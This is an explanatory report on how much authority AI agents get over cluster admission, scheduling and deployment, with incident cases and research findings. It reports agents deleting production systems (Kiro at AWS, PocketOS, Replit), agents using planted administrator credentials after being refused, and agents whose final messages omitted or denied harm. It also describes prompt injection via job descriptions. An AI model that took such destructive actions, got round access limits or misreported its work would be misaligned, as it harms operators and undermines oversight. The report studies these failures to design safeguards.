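# Limiting AI systems' authority over scheduling and deployment: why some developers keep humans as the final decision-makers

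## Admission, scheduling and deployment decisions, and who holds the final say

Operators of large computer systems constantly decide which work to accept, which machines will do it, and when to release new software to users. Ordinary programs make many of these decisions by following rules that engineers wrote. More recently, engineers have begun to connect AI agents to the same systems. An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools. It can read logs, look for the cause of a fault, propose a schedule and, if its operator permits, change the running system. Limiting an agent's authority means deciding which of these actions it may take alone and which must wait for a person or pass a fixed rule. Some operators, including some AI developers, keep a human as the final decision-maker. That commitment means different things depending on the decision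 and the point at which the human gets involved.

### One job, three decisions

Suppose a team wants to train a fraud-detection model and requests 64 processors on its company's computing cluster, a large pool of machines managed together. Admission is the decision whether to accept the job. Scheduling determines when the accepted job runs, on which machines, and what other work it may displace. When training ends, the team has a new model that could replace the one now screening customers' payments. Deployment is the release of that model, or of any new software or configuration, into production, the running systems that real users depend on.

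Programs have long made admission and scheduling decisions. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes a cluster manager that Google had used for a decade. Each user has a quota, which caps the resources their jobs may request at a given priority, typically for some months. Borg immediately rejects any job that exceeds the quota. For an accepted job, the scheduler lists the machines with enough room, counting as free any resources held by lower-priority tasks it could evict. It then scores these machines, partly on how few tasks it would have to kill, and picks one. If the machine is still too full, Borg kills tasks from the lowest priority upward until the new one fits. No one approves these decisions as they happen, but people set the quotas beforehand and wrote the rule that production-priority tasks may not evict one another.

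The line between admission and scheduling differs between systems. Borg may admit a low-priority job and then leave it waiting for machines. In the *Overview* documentation for Kueue, a job-queueing system for Kubernetes clusters, "admitted" means that a job may now start, so a job still waiting for quota has not been admitted. Kueue can also admit some jobs at reduced size, so a job that requests 64 processors might get 48. Staff on these two systems would therefore have to do quite different things under a policy that "a person must approve admission".

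Deployment took longer to automate. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 97% of Meta's release pipelines for services that run in containers (isolated software packages) worked without manual intervention. In early 2018, only 12% of services had fully automated deployment. Meta's tool updates a small share of a service's running copies, waits, compares measures such as error rates and delays with their earlier values, and continues only if the health checks pass. About 5.4% of deployments failed, most of them in early phases with little or no effect on production, and developers reverted or patched 0.92% of finished deployments by hand. About 44% of the pipelines delivered machine-learning models, so a fraud model could well go live at such a company without anyone approving it. An operator who hands decisions like these to an AI agent is often replacing another program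 rather than a person.

### What a language model changes

Borg's scheduler can only choose a machine for a task or leave the task waiting. An agent with an administrator's tools could satisfy the same request by raising the job's priority, shrinking a neighbour's allocation, editing the quota or deleting a job that looks abandoned. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies that adopt agents, distinguishes agents from automation on this basis. A fully scripted workflow counts as automation, while an agent is appropriate where people can state the goal and the constraints but not the steps. This flexibility makes agents attractive, but it also means that nobody has a complete list of what the system might do unless someone restricts its tools. The guide therefore separates autonomy, the degree to which an agent works out its own way to a goal, from authority,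 the permissions that an organization grants it, since an agent can plan for hours without permission to change anything.

Output also varies from run to run. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models each perform 19 small office-type tasks ten times, using simulated tools. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The values they passed to those tools were less consistent, at 0.69. These differences did no measurable harm in the test, since a search for "Alice" and one for "alice" find the same contact. In scheduling, though, a different value can mean that a job gets 46 processors instead of 64, or a different priority. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the numbers are a poor guide to current agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covered 60,000 agent runs,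 found that results still differed between identical runs even when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero.

Operators have relied on simulation to test changes before making them. Google's engineers can load a saved state of a cluster into a simulator that contains Borg's production code and see which jobs a planned change would evict. Simulation is less useful with an AI agent, because each run shows only one of the things the agent might do.

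The third difference is where the reasons come from. Borg reads a job's priority from a number and checks it against a quota. An agent may read a support ticket, a chat thread or the job's description, where someone has typed that the director wants this run treated as urgent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warned that language models have no internal boundary between instructions and data. Both are text from which the model predicts the next piece of text. Anyone who can write into a field that the agent reads can therefore try to steer it, and David C doubts that any fix will remove the weakness entirely. David C advises constraining the system's actions with deterministic safeguards, which are fixed rules or programs that give the same verdict for the same input, whoever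 proposed the action. David C also passes on the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. An agent reading the fraud team's job description could then do only what the fraud team could do, which does not include evicting another team's work.

### The decision chain

An agent can heavily influence a decision without making it, so identifying who decided requires dividing the decision into stages. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) uses eight stages, though real systems may merge, skip or repeat some of them. It surveys 39 studies of language models that help run services across large data centres and the smaller machines closer to users. The table applies the stages to the moment when the 64-processor job reaches a full cluster.

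| Stage | What happens to the 64-processor job | Who could hold the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Someone or something collects the state of the machines, the queue and the team's quota | Monitoring programs, or an agent that chooses its own queries |
| Interpret | "We need this by Friday" becomes a deadline and a priority | The agent, or the engineer who fills in the request form |
| Plan | Options appear: wait until night, run on 48 processors, evict two batch jobs | The agent, or an optimization program |
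| Validate | A check compares each option with capacity, quota and the eviction rules | A deterministic check, or a human reviewer |
| Select | One option wins, say the eviction | The scheduler's scoring formula, the agent or an engineer |
| Authorize | The eviction receives permission to go ahead | A cluster administrator, a standing policy, or the agent within a set limit |
| Act | The two batch jobs stop and the training job starts | The cluster manager, or an agent that holds the credentials itself |
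| Monitor and recover | Someone or something confirms that the training runs and that the evicted jobs return, and corrects matters if not | A monitoring program, the engineer on call or the agent |

Final authority is the power to decide whether a proposed action takes effect. Formally, it belongs to whoever authorizes the action, but it can shift in practice. If the administrator approves every proposal, the selection stage effectively determines what happens. If the agent holds the credentials to stop jobs, it can act without authorization unless something makes it wait. Earlier stages matter too, because an administrator cannot approve an option that the agent left out. Wu and colleagues call a model's role decision-enabling when it supplies evidence, objectives or candidates for someone else to choose from, and decision-direct when it specifies the proposed action. A model in either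 role may have no say over whether the action happens.

Passing validation does not give a plan permission to run. A plan to evict two batch jobs may satisfy every rule on capacity and priority and still be a poor idea the day before the jobs' owners have to report results. Wu and colleagues argue that a check matters only if it can prevent, redirect or reverse the action. They also do not treat review by a second language model as equivalent to review by a solver, a policy program or a human, any of which can apply an outside standard.

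A system can carry out an action without achieving its purpose. In one of the surveyed studies, model-generated repair scripts completed 71.9% of their tasks, but only 25% of the repairs succeeded. Similarly, a cluster could start a training job on command while the jobs it evicted never resume.

Admission, scheduling and deployment each go through the chain separately, and a different party can hold authority over each. A quota program might authorize the job's admission, while an administrator authorizes the eviction and an automated pipeline authorizes the release of the finished model. Authority over a single kind of decision can also depend on risk. One security system in the survey responds to lower-risk threats automatically and passes higher-risk ones to experts.

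### Three forms of human control

A person can approve each action, so that an eviction waits at an approval gate until an authorized person accepts or rejects it. A person can instead set rules that a program enforces, such as that no training job may evict anything that serves customers. Or the agent can act by default while a person keeps the power to override or stop it. An operator could truthfully describe all three arrangements as keeping a human as the final decision-maker.

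The phrase "human in the loop" covers several different roles. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), it merges several traditions: in aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorizes consequential acts; and in machine learning, human responses serve as training material. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the practical objection that the person may be involved at very different points, from setting the goal to investigating an incident afterwards, and sees different information at each. For example, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of its commands.

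Sources disagree about whether approval counts as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that distinguishes a human *in* the loop, without whose contribution the process produces nothing, from a human *on* the loop, who stands outside the normal course of events and can prevent, change or override the result. Under this taxonomy, only the human on the loop provides oversight in the full sense, and approval given as a matter of routine provides none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broader definition. It counts approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review as forms of oversight, and recommends choosing among them by risk and reversibility, because people cannot approve every action in a long chain. The broader definition seems right about final authority, since an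 administrator whose click is required for the eviction has the power to refuse it. But as the stricter definition recognises, the click does not show whether the administrator exercised any judgement.

Neither side says much about rules, even though people have exercised much of their control over Borg through quotas and eviction rules. The scheduler applies a rule such as "production tasks may not evict one another" to every request at its own speed, without the rule's writers present, and makes no exception for a persuasive job description. But rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw, and an agent with broader tools than Borg's scheduler will encounter more situations the writers did not foresee.

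An override is useful only to the extent that there is still something to save. Borg kills the tasks it evicts and puts them back in the queue rather than pausing them, and the advance notice that lets a task save its work arrives about 80% of the time. An administrator who halts an agent after a bad eviction can prevent the next one but cannot recover computation that the task never saved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it notification rather than control when an agent commits an irreversible action before asking.

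Actual products mix the forms. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, provides five modes, including approval only for high-risk situations and inspection after the fact. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the settings "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" and "Full Access". *AuthorityLens* (2026) uses Codex to argue that authority should be measured for each configuration rather than for the agent, since the same software can have fundamentally different relations to its user. Likewise, a claim that humans make the final decision applies to particular settings and actions, and somebody can change the settings.

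### What published systems do

Across their 39 studies, Wu and colleagues found a fairly consistent division of labour. Language models interpret requests and evidence, generate candidates and plan repairs, while other components commonly handle feasibility checks, authorization and execution. In scheduling, that component is usually an optimizer or the cluster's own scheduler; in configuration, a validator or policy mechanism; and in repair, a restricted tool interface or a human approval step. The most authority the evidence supported giving a model was closed-loop repair, in which the model acts, observes the outcome and acts again within explicit limits on tools and actions.

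To find the 39 studies, Wu and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, on 26 July 2026 for work published since 2023. The search returned 1,808 records, and removing duplicates and plainly irrelevant items left 1,200. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek then assessed each title and abstract under two different prompts, and 421 records passed. People read those in full. The full-text review and papers traced through citations produced 41 studies, two of which were dropped because they were magazine articles.

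The screening is the weakest part of the survey. The same model made both assessments and probably repeated some of its mistakes, so the fact that they disagreed on the eligibility of only 85 records shows consistency, not accuracy. Wu and colleagues report no human check of the 779 records the model rejected, although tracing citations would have recovered some of them. The model also helped extract passages from the full texts, but the team manually checked the evidence used in the survey. The result is also limited as a guide for operators. Wu and colleagues report that other components "commonly" keep authority, but not how many of the 39 systems work that way. Their search also excluded studies in which the language model is merely the workload, so the survey does not cover how AI developers govern the training of their own models.

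In the neighbouring field of incident response, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, classified 22 systems by the strongest action each took in tests without a new human decision. Fourteen only gave advice, six ran their own investigations but could change nothing, and two changed the running system within predefined limits. No system fell in the category between these last two, where an agent prepares or executes a specific change after a person has approved it. Many people would picture that arrangement on hearing that a human has the final say. For software release, *From Assistance to Agency* (2026) describes agents that work inside approval structures under human control.

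This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the first two surveys share several systems, including Microsoft's diagnostic tool RCACopilot. It also concerns what designers chose to build and test. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compare the same agent with and without authority over its actions, so the division may be popular without being safer. Researchers may withhold authority because tests in which an agent can damage a live service are expensive to run.

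## Production failures after AI agents were allowed to act

Some companies have let agents change live services, and several of the resulting failures became public in 2026. Agents deleted parts of running systems at Amazon's cloud business and at PocketOS, a small software company. Amazon's online store also had a series of outages, though AI's role in them is disputed. In each case, people disagreed about whether to blame the AI or the access and procedures around it.

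### Amazon's Cost Explorer outage, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, resolve a problem in a live system. Kiro had the permissions of an engineer's role, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup the service ran in. The service was interrupted for 13 hours. This account comes largely from four people who spoke to the Financial Times, whose February 2026 report GeekWire summarized.

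In a public statement, Amazon blamed user error, saying that the role was misconfigured and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting.

Amazon's explanation is incomplete because Kiro asks for approval by default. A role's permissions determine which commands will succeed, not whether the agent waits for approval before issuing them. Either somebody approved the deletion, or somebody had configured Kiro to proceed without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the latter, but Amazon's statement doesn't make clear which happened.

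No second engineer had to approve the action either. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the company's AI tools had operator-level permissions and that AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards. Amazon describes the new rule as "mandatory peer review for production access", but The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If colleagues review only whether to grant access, an agent with approved access could still delete an environment.

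Amazon said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the Financial Times's sources. The newspaper also reported a second AI-related outage, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is about which part of the company it affected.

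Amazon's engineers were also under some pressure to use the tool. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. By October 2026, Amazon had revised its guideline so that outcomes matter more than which tools an engineer uses (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*).

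### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It used a credential it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created that credential to manage web domains and did not know that it gave authority over everything in the account. The deletion, which took nine seconds, removed the production database and its backups.

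Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. The same request made through Railway's website would have waited 48 hours, with an option to undo it. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a credential to particular operations or environments. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower credentials existed, including ones for a single project, but conceded that the process of creating a credential did not make the right choice obvious.

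PocketOS had also relied on written instructions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its rules. One rule it quoted banned destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user requested them. That rule did not literally cover storage volumes, but another rule, against guessing, plainly applied. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composes such a reply afterward, in answer to a question.

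On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long PocketOS had waited to learn whether Railway could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway had recovered it by 27 April. Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, however they are requested, and also delays the deletion of backups.

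### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

Amazon's online store failed repeatedly in early March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure on 5 March that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices.

Unlike in the other two cases, nobody has reported that an agent itself changed the store's systems in these outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer therefore had final authority and used it to carry out a bad suggestion. Amazon adds that its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The incident was probably the disruption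 of 2 March, when the store showed wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV reports that Amazon's internal documents listed its AI assistant Q as a partial trigger of that disruption.

Most of the figures in circulation come from three news organizations that obtained internal documents. The documents' main author was Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's technical foundations. NDTV took its figures from Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*.

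| Claim | Original reporting | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting | Financial Times, which saw both versions | One recent incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| More senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes | Financial Times, from an email by Treadwell | False: Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |
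| "Controlled friction" for changes to the most important retail systems | CNBC and Business Insider | The statement does not address it |
| A 90-day reset on about 335 critical systems, with two reviewers for each change | Business Insider | The statement does not address it |
| 120,000 lost orders from the 2 March incident and 6.3 million from that of 5 March | Business Insider | The statement gives no figures |

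The reports of senior sign-off and Amazon's denial cannot both be right as they stand. According to Fortune (2026), Treadwell's email proposed to implement the requirement at a meeting, so the plan may have changed. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a narrower denial, in which Amazon rejects the claim that junior and mid-level engineers need senior approval for *every* AI-assisted change. The 90-day reset is easier to reconcile with Amazon's position because, according to Business Insider, it applies to changes in particular systems whether or not an engineer used AI. Amazon could therefore impose it and still truthfully deny having made new rules for AI users.

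The 5 March incident led to about fifty times as many lost orders as the one linked to Q. According to documents that NDTV describes, the larger incident happened because someone deployed a production change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Treadwell's diagnosis, in Business Insider's account, included bypassed authorization and changes with a large blast radius, meaning that one mistake could harm much of the system and many of its users. Both problems can arise without AI.

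### Judgement or permissions?

Amazon's defence of Kiro is partly right, since a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But Kiro chose deletion as the way to solve the problem. Abdelwahab puts more weight on that choice, arguing that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift and that it may not recognise that a business depends on the volume it is about to delete. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to continue, but offers no measurements for this comparison. Both companies also have an interest in where the blame falls, since Amazon sells the agent and Railway ran the interface that accepted the deletion.

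The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the database without the account-wide credential, and it would not have done so if it had stopped to ask about the mismatch. Both causes were necessary, so the incident alone cannot show which matters more. Finding out would require an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt published incidents offline in two versions, identical except that the second lacked the hazard blamed in the original report. In one of these incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent at the software platform Replit deleted a production database. In the first version, the program's tests used the production database, so an agent that ran them to check a repair would wipe its records. In the second, the tests used a temporary database. Across 108 replications, five recent models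 caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between the models explained 2%.

This result supports changing the agent's surroundings, but the agent's judgement may still matter a good deal. In these tests, the surroundings include the wording of the task as well as the agent's access. The five models were also fairly similar in ability, which limits how much of the variation the choice of model could explain. Older or weaker models repeated 23 incidents that none of the five had. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, did harm in 12% of sessions on a subset where the five ranged from 15% to 35%.

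Wang and colleagues also found that many agents did harm because they did not recognize the hazard. In the replications that each model failed most often, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. Adding a warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence cut this to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to at most 62% for the other models. Restating the rule in the user's message left harm at 67% to 80%. But in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had recognized the hazard and went ahead anyway, and no warning helped in those cases. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, had not checked what the deletion would affect. Crane did not know how much access the credential gave either, so the agent should have asked.

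In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) had six small open-weight models perform maintenance tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems, first with each system's default access and then with the restricted access its documentation recommends. In an analysis added after the first results, they counted losses of original records. Restricted access eliminated these losses on two systems. It left them almost unchanged on four, because the recommended permissions blocked the deletion of whole tables but still allowed the deletion of rows, and an agent whose job includes deleting rows can delete the wrong ones. With default access, the share of trials with permanent losses also varied by model, from 3.0% to 16.8%, about as widely as it varied by database system.

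Restricted agents sometimes found a way around their limits, as the PocketOS agent did. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in a table, and agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. All six models were far smaller than those companies usually use for such work, so the rates may not apply to larger models, but the gap in the recommended permissions would exist for any model.

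### What each diagnosis implies

If the agent's judgement is at fault, the operator needs a better model, clearer warnings or a person who approves destructive steps. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, none of the five models did any harm when a simulated user approved only actions that the task called for. However, GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, completed only 26% of tasks (7 of 27) with this approval step, compared with 40% (94 of 234) with no defence. A real person might also approve a harmful action that the simulated user would refuse.

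If access is the problem, the operator should keep production credentials away from the agent and give it only the permissions its task requires. This works however the model behaves, but it doesn't help when the task requires a dangerous permission.

Recovery helps under either diagnosis. Kaya and colleagues scripted a set of typical mistakes on four database systems, and the vendors' minimum backup arrangements restored the tracked records every time they were lost. Instructions had failed at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club, a company whose agent deleted its production database in February 2026, but Kaya and colleagues point out that all three got their data back from a layer the agent could not reach.

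The companies' fixes did not fully match the causes they identified. Amazon blamed a problem with access but added a human reviewer. Railway focused on the agent's judgement, then delayed deletions for everyone. That choice makes sense because Railway cannot retrain its customers' agents but can change its own interface within a week. For most operators, narrower access and recoverable deletion are the better place to start. The agent's judgement then matters most for harmful actions that its legitimate permissions still allow.

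### What incident reports leave out

Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the Kiro deletion in their simulation of cloud operations, though this does not discredit the original report. News reports described the harmful action but not the conversation and tool outputs that preceded it, so the team had to guess at them. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a reasonable request led Kiro to the deletion or whether the agent made a bad decision despite clear evidence. Incident reports also seldom include the model's version or standing instructions.

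Basic facts in incident reports can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. Agents' own accounts are unreliable. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm.

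Public reports also miss dangerous setups that happen to do no damage. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes an anonymous team whose agents ran without approval prompts and could reach production databases. Two agents deleted production tables. Both tables were scratch copies that the developers meant to rebuild, so the organization recorded no incident. On another task, the same agents could have deleted something valuable.

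Counts of incidents are a poor measure of risk. Wang and colleagues found 63 suitable incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, including some inside AI developers' own tests. The increase could reflect worse agents, more agents or more attentive reporters. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which holds 487 records, separates actual harm from researchers' demonstrations and attributes failures to a combination of model behaviour, credentials and delegated authority. The registry can show which combinations recur, but not how often agents with those combinations work without trouble. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found the same gap in the evidence on ways to contain agents, which consisted of incident reports and accounts from single organizations, with no controlled comparison.

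These reports also cannot show whether agents fail more often than human operators or older automation. In October 2025, two months before the Kiro incident, a bug in ordinary automation software caused a 15-hour AWS outage that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services. That outage did far more damage than Kiro's, but two incidents are too few to compare failure rates. A fair comparison would need the number of changes that agents and people each attempted, on similar tasks with similar permissions, and the harm that followed. It would also need to count the outages that agents shortened or prevented, which rarely produce an incident report. Neither Amazon's statements nor Railway's post contains these figures.

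## Weighing human approval against delegation

Operators have to decide which changes an agent may make alone, even though incident records cannot show whether agents make fewer mistakes than people. Requiring human approval delays correct changes as well as harmful ones. Google's *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, is one of the fullest public accounts of the risks of delegation and the limits of human approval. It describes how the company uses agents in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running. They warn that a faulty agent can do wide damage quickly, but also argue that human review cannot keep up with the changes AI now produces. Google develops and sells AI models, so its warnings about agents deserve somewhat more weight than its enthusiasm for them.

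### What a person can add

An agent has only the information that its model, tools and documents supply. A cluster's records may show that two batch jobs have low priority and have produced nothing for a week, but not that the finance team needs the results for a filing on Monday. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, forecasts that agents will find and remove "zombie infrastructure", such as idle development environments, on their own. A program can measure whether an environment is idle, but whether anyone still needs it depends on people's plans. CNCF keeps manual review for complex and high-risk decisions because, it argues, only human judgement can assess the whole risk.

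Much of this context can be written down, though, and an agent can read more of it than a person can. Google's risk check uses the time of day, active incidents, deployments in progress and the error budget, which is the amount of failure a service may still incur in a given period. Directing traffic away from one group of machines may be safe at night and dangerous at the regional peak, and a program can distinguish the two cases. An engineer woken at three in the morning may not know about Monday's filing either. The need for context is therefore a reason to require approval from someone who has the missing information, in this example the owner of the batch jobs rather than whoever is on call.

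Speed is a separate worry. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect an agent's failure to spread faster and reach further than a human operator's, and they fear that agents reacting to anomalies will amplify them. For example, an agent might move traffic away from an overloaded site, overload the next site and respond by moving the traffic again. A person who had to approve each move would probably notice the pattern by the third. But a cap on moves per hour would also break the loop, without requiring anyone to be on duty. Google takes this second approach and wants tools that cannot take down production on their own, regardless of who or what calls them. A cap works when the damage comes from repetition, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single command.

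The case for human approval is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, because checking them afterward is too late. Rollback can undo a bad change by returning to an earlier version, but it works less well as changes become more frequent. If dozens of changes have followed the faulty one, going back to the last good version also removes the bug fixes and security patches among them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose switches that disable a single feature, and AI-written repairs that leave the other changes in place. The switches seem safer, since a repair written during an incident is another AI-generated change, made under time pressure.

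An operator can often make an action reversible instead of having someone approve it. Railway did this when it delayed every deletion by 48 hours. Paying an outside account, emailing every customer and publishing private data are harder to make reversible because their effects leave the system immediately. A compulsory delay before such an action gives someone time to cancel it, but someone has to check the action during the delay, which is effectively human approval.

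Human approval can also protect against manipulated inputs, such as a job description that falsely claims urgency. A reviewer who knows that the director never called the job urgent can stop the agent from evicting other work for it. But a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may just see the false claim repeated, so reviewers need evidence that the attacker could not have written. Software can check for such evidence too. Google's execution layer checks that a proposed action targets an open incident, although this does little good if the attacker can also open one. Restricting what the agent can do limits the damage even when neither the agent nor the reviewer detects the false claim, so approval makes more sense as a second defence than as the first.

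Finally, someone has to answer for the result. CNCF describes manual review as "strategic friction" and gives accountability as one of its purposes. An approval identifies who accepted a risk, which a customer who has lost data will want to know.

People can still be accountable for decisions they did not approve individually. Those who set Borg's quotas and eviction rules are responsible for what the scheduler does under them. Google gives each agent an identity separate from any human's and keeps a permanent record of its actions, so investigators can establish which agent did what. That record does not identify who should have prevented a bad action, so an operator also needs a named owner for each agent's permissions. Individual approvals can even lead people to wrongly blame the engineer who approved a bad request instead of the manager who gave that engineer eighty requests to review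 in one shift.

### What waiting costs

The most direct argument for delegation is that an outage continues while a fix waits for approval. Google gives the agents that gather information about an alert roughly two minutes, because any delay in fixing the problem is harmful. The company reports that a tool that suggests a likely cause cut the average time to mitigation, the point at which the problem stops affecting users, by 10% in a controlled comparison. It also reports that AI-assembled dashboards for each incident cut this time by about 44% for the incidents they cover.

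These savings are weak evidence of how much time approval takes, because in both cases the AI investigated and people still chose the fix. Google's agent AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents and carries out fixes for minor ones without approval, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how much time this saves compared with asking first. The saving must vary a great deal. If engineers need 40 minutes to find a cause and one minute to approve the fix, removing the approval saves one minute. If the fix is obvious but the engineer on call needs 15 minutes to wake up and log in, removing the approval saves nearly the whole delay. An organization can find out which situation is more common by recording when each proposal was ready and when somebody approved it.

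Human approval also becomes harder to sustain as the volume of changes grows. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, engineering organizations want AI to quadruple the number of code changes they produce, and line-by-line review will not scale to four or ten times as much code. A team that reviews 60 changes a day at ten minutes each spends ten hours on review. At 240 changes, it would spend 40 hours, a full day's work for five people. Google's approach is to have engineers review designs, intentions and policies before the AI writes the code, and to have automated systems check the code itself.

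The fourfold increase is a target, however, and a company decides how many changes to accept. If it cannot check them all, it can slow its agents down. Urgent security fixes may then wait behind cosmetic ones, but the company does not have to give up review just because there are more changes. Approving designs also does not fully replace reviewing code, because an engineer who approves a sound plan for resizing a cluster will not see that the code contains the wrong number of machines.

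Defenders of delegation can also point out that people make mistakes, as they did in Amazon's retail outages. A fair comparison measures the agent against real engineers, who get tired and interrupted, and the agent may well perform better on some tasks.

A reviewer can be useful without being better than the agent, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose an agent gets one change in a hundred wrong, and an engineer doing the same work alone would get five wrong. The engineer might still stop most of the agent's errors by knowing things the agent doesn't, such as which customer is launching a product. But an excellent engineer who sees only the agent's own account of the change may add almost nothing.

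Skill at one step of a task does not guarantee skill at the next. In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, a survey of how network operators have automated their work, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude that the degree of automation is a poor guide to whether a system can be trusted to change a network. They argue that what a system can infer, what it can verify and what it has permission to execute should match. An agent might diagnose faults better than any engineer but be unable to test whether its repair is safe. Evidence that people make worse diagnoses is therefore a reason to delegate diagnosis but not, by itself, the repair.

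The last drawback of routine approvals is that they divert engineers' attention from other work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect reviewers who try to keep up with AI-generated code to tire and start approving without looking. This supports requiring fewer approvals, but not eliminating them. At Google, AI Operator still needs an engineer's consent for critical operations, and the execution layer requires approval for an autonomous request when it detects unusual risk.

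Removing the routine cases also has a drawback, because engineers learn from them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that do not scale, and want engineers to design the agents' limits instead. But their scheme leaves unfamiliar, multi-step incidents to people at every level of autonomy except the highest. Those people would face the hardest incidents after losing their practice on the easy ones, and skill at designing limits may not help much during an outage.

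### A break-even test

Several of these arguments concern quantities that an operator can estimate. Reviewing a given type of change pays when

**p × c × H > d**

Here p is the chance that a change is harmful, c is the share of harmful changes that reviewers catch, H is the average harm from such a change, and d is the loss from review and delay per change. The left side is the average harm that review prevents per change, counting the large majority of changes that are harmless.

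In a hypothetical example, each change a team's agent proposes has a 1% chance of causing harm. A harmful change costs $50,000 on average, and each review costs $150 in wages and delay.

| | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented per change (p × c × H) | $300 | $100 |
| Cost of review per change (d) | $150 | $150 |
| Net result per change | $150 gained | $50 lost |
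| Net result over 10,000 changes | $1.5 million gained | $500,000 lost |

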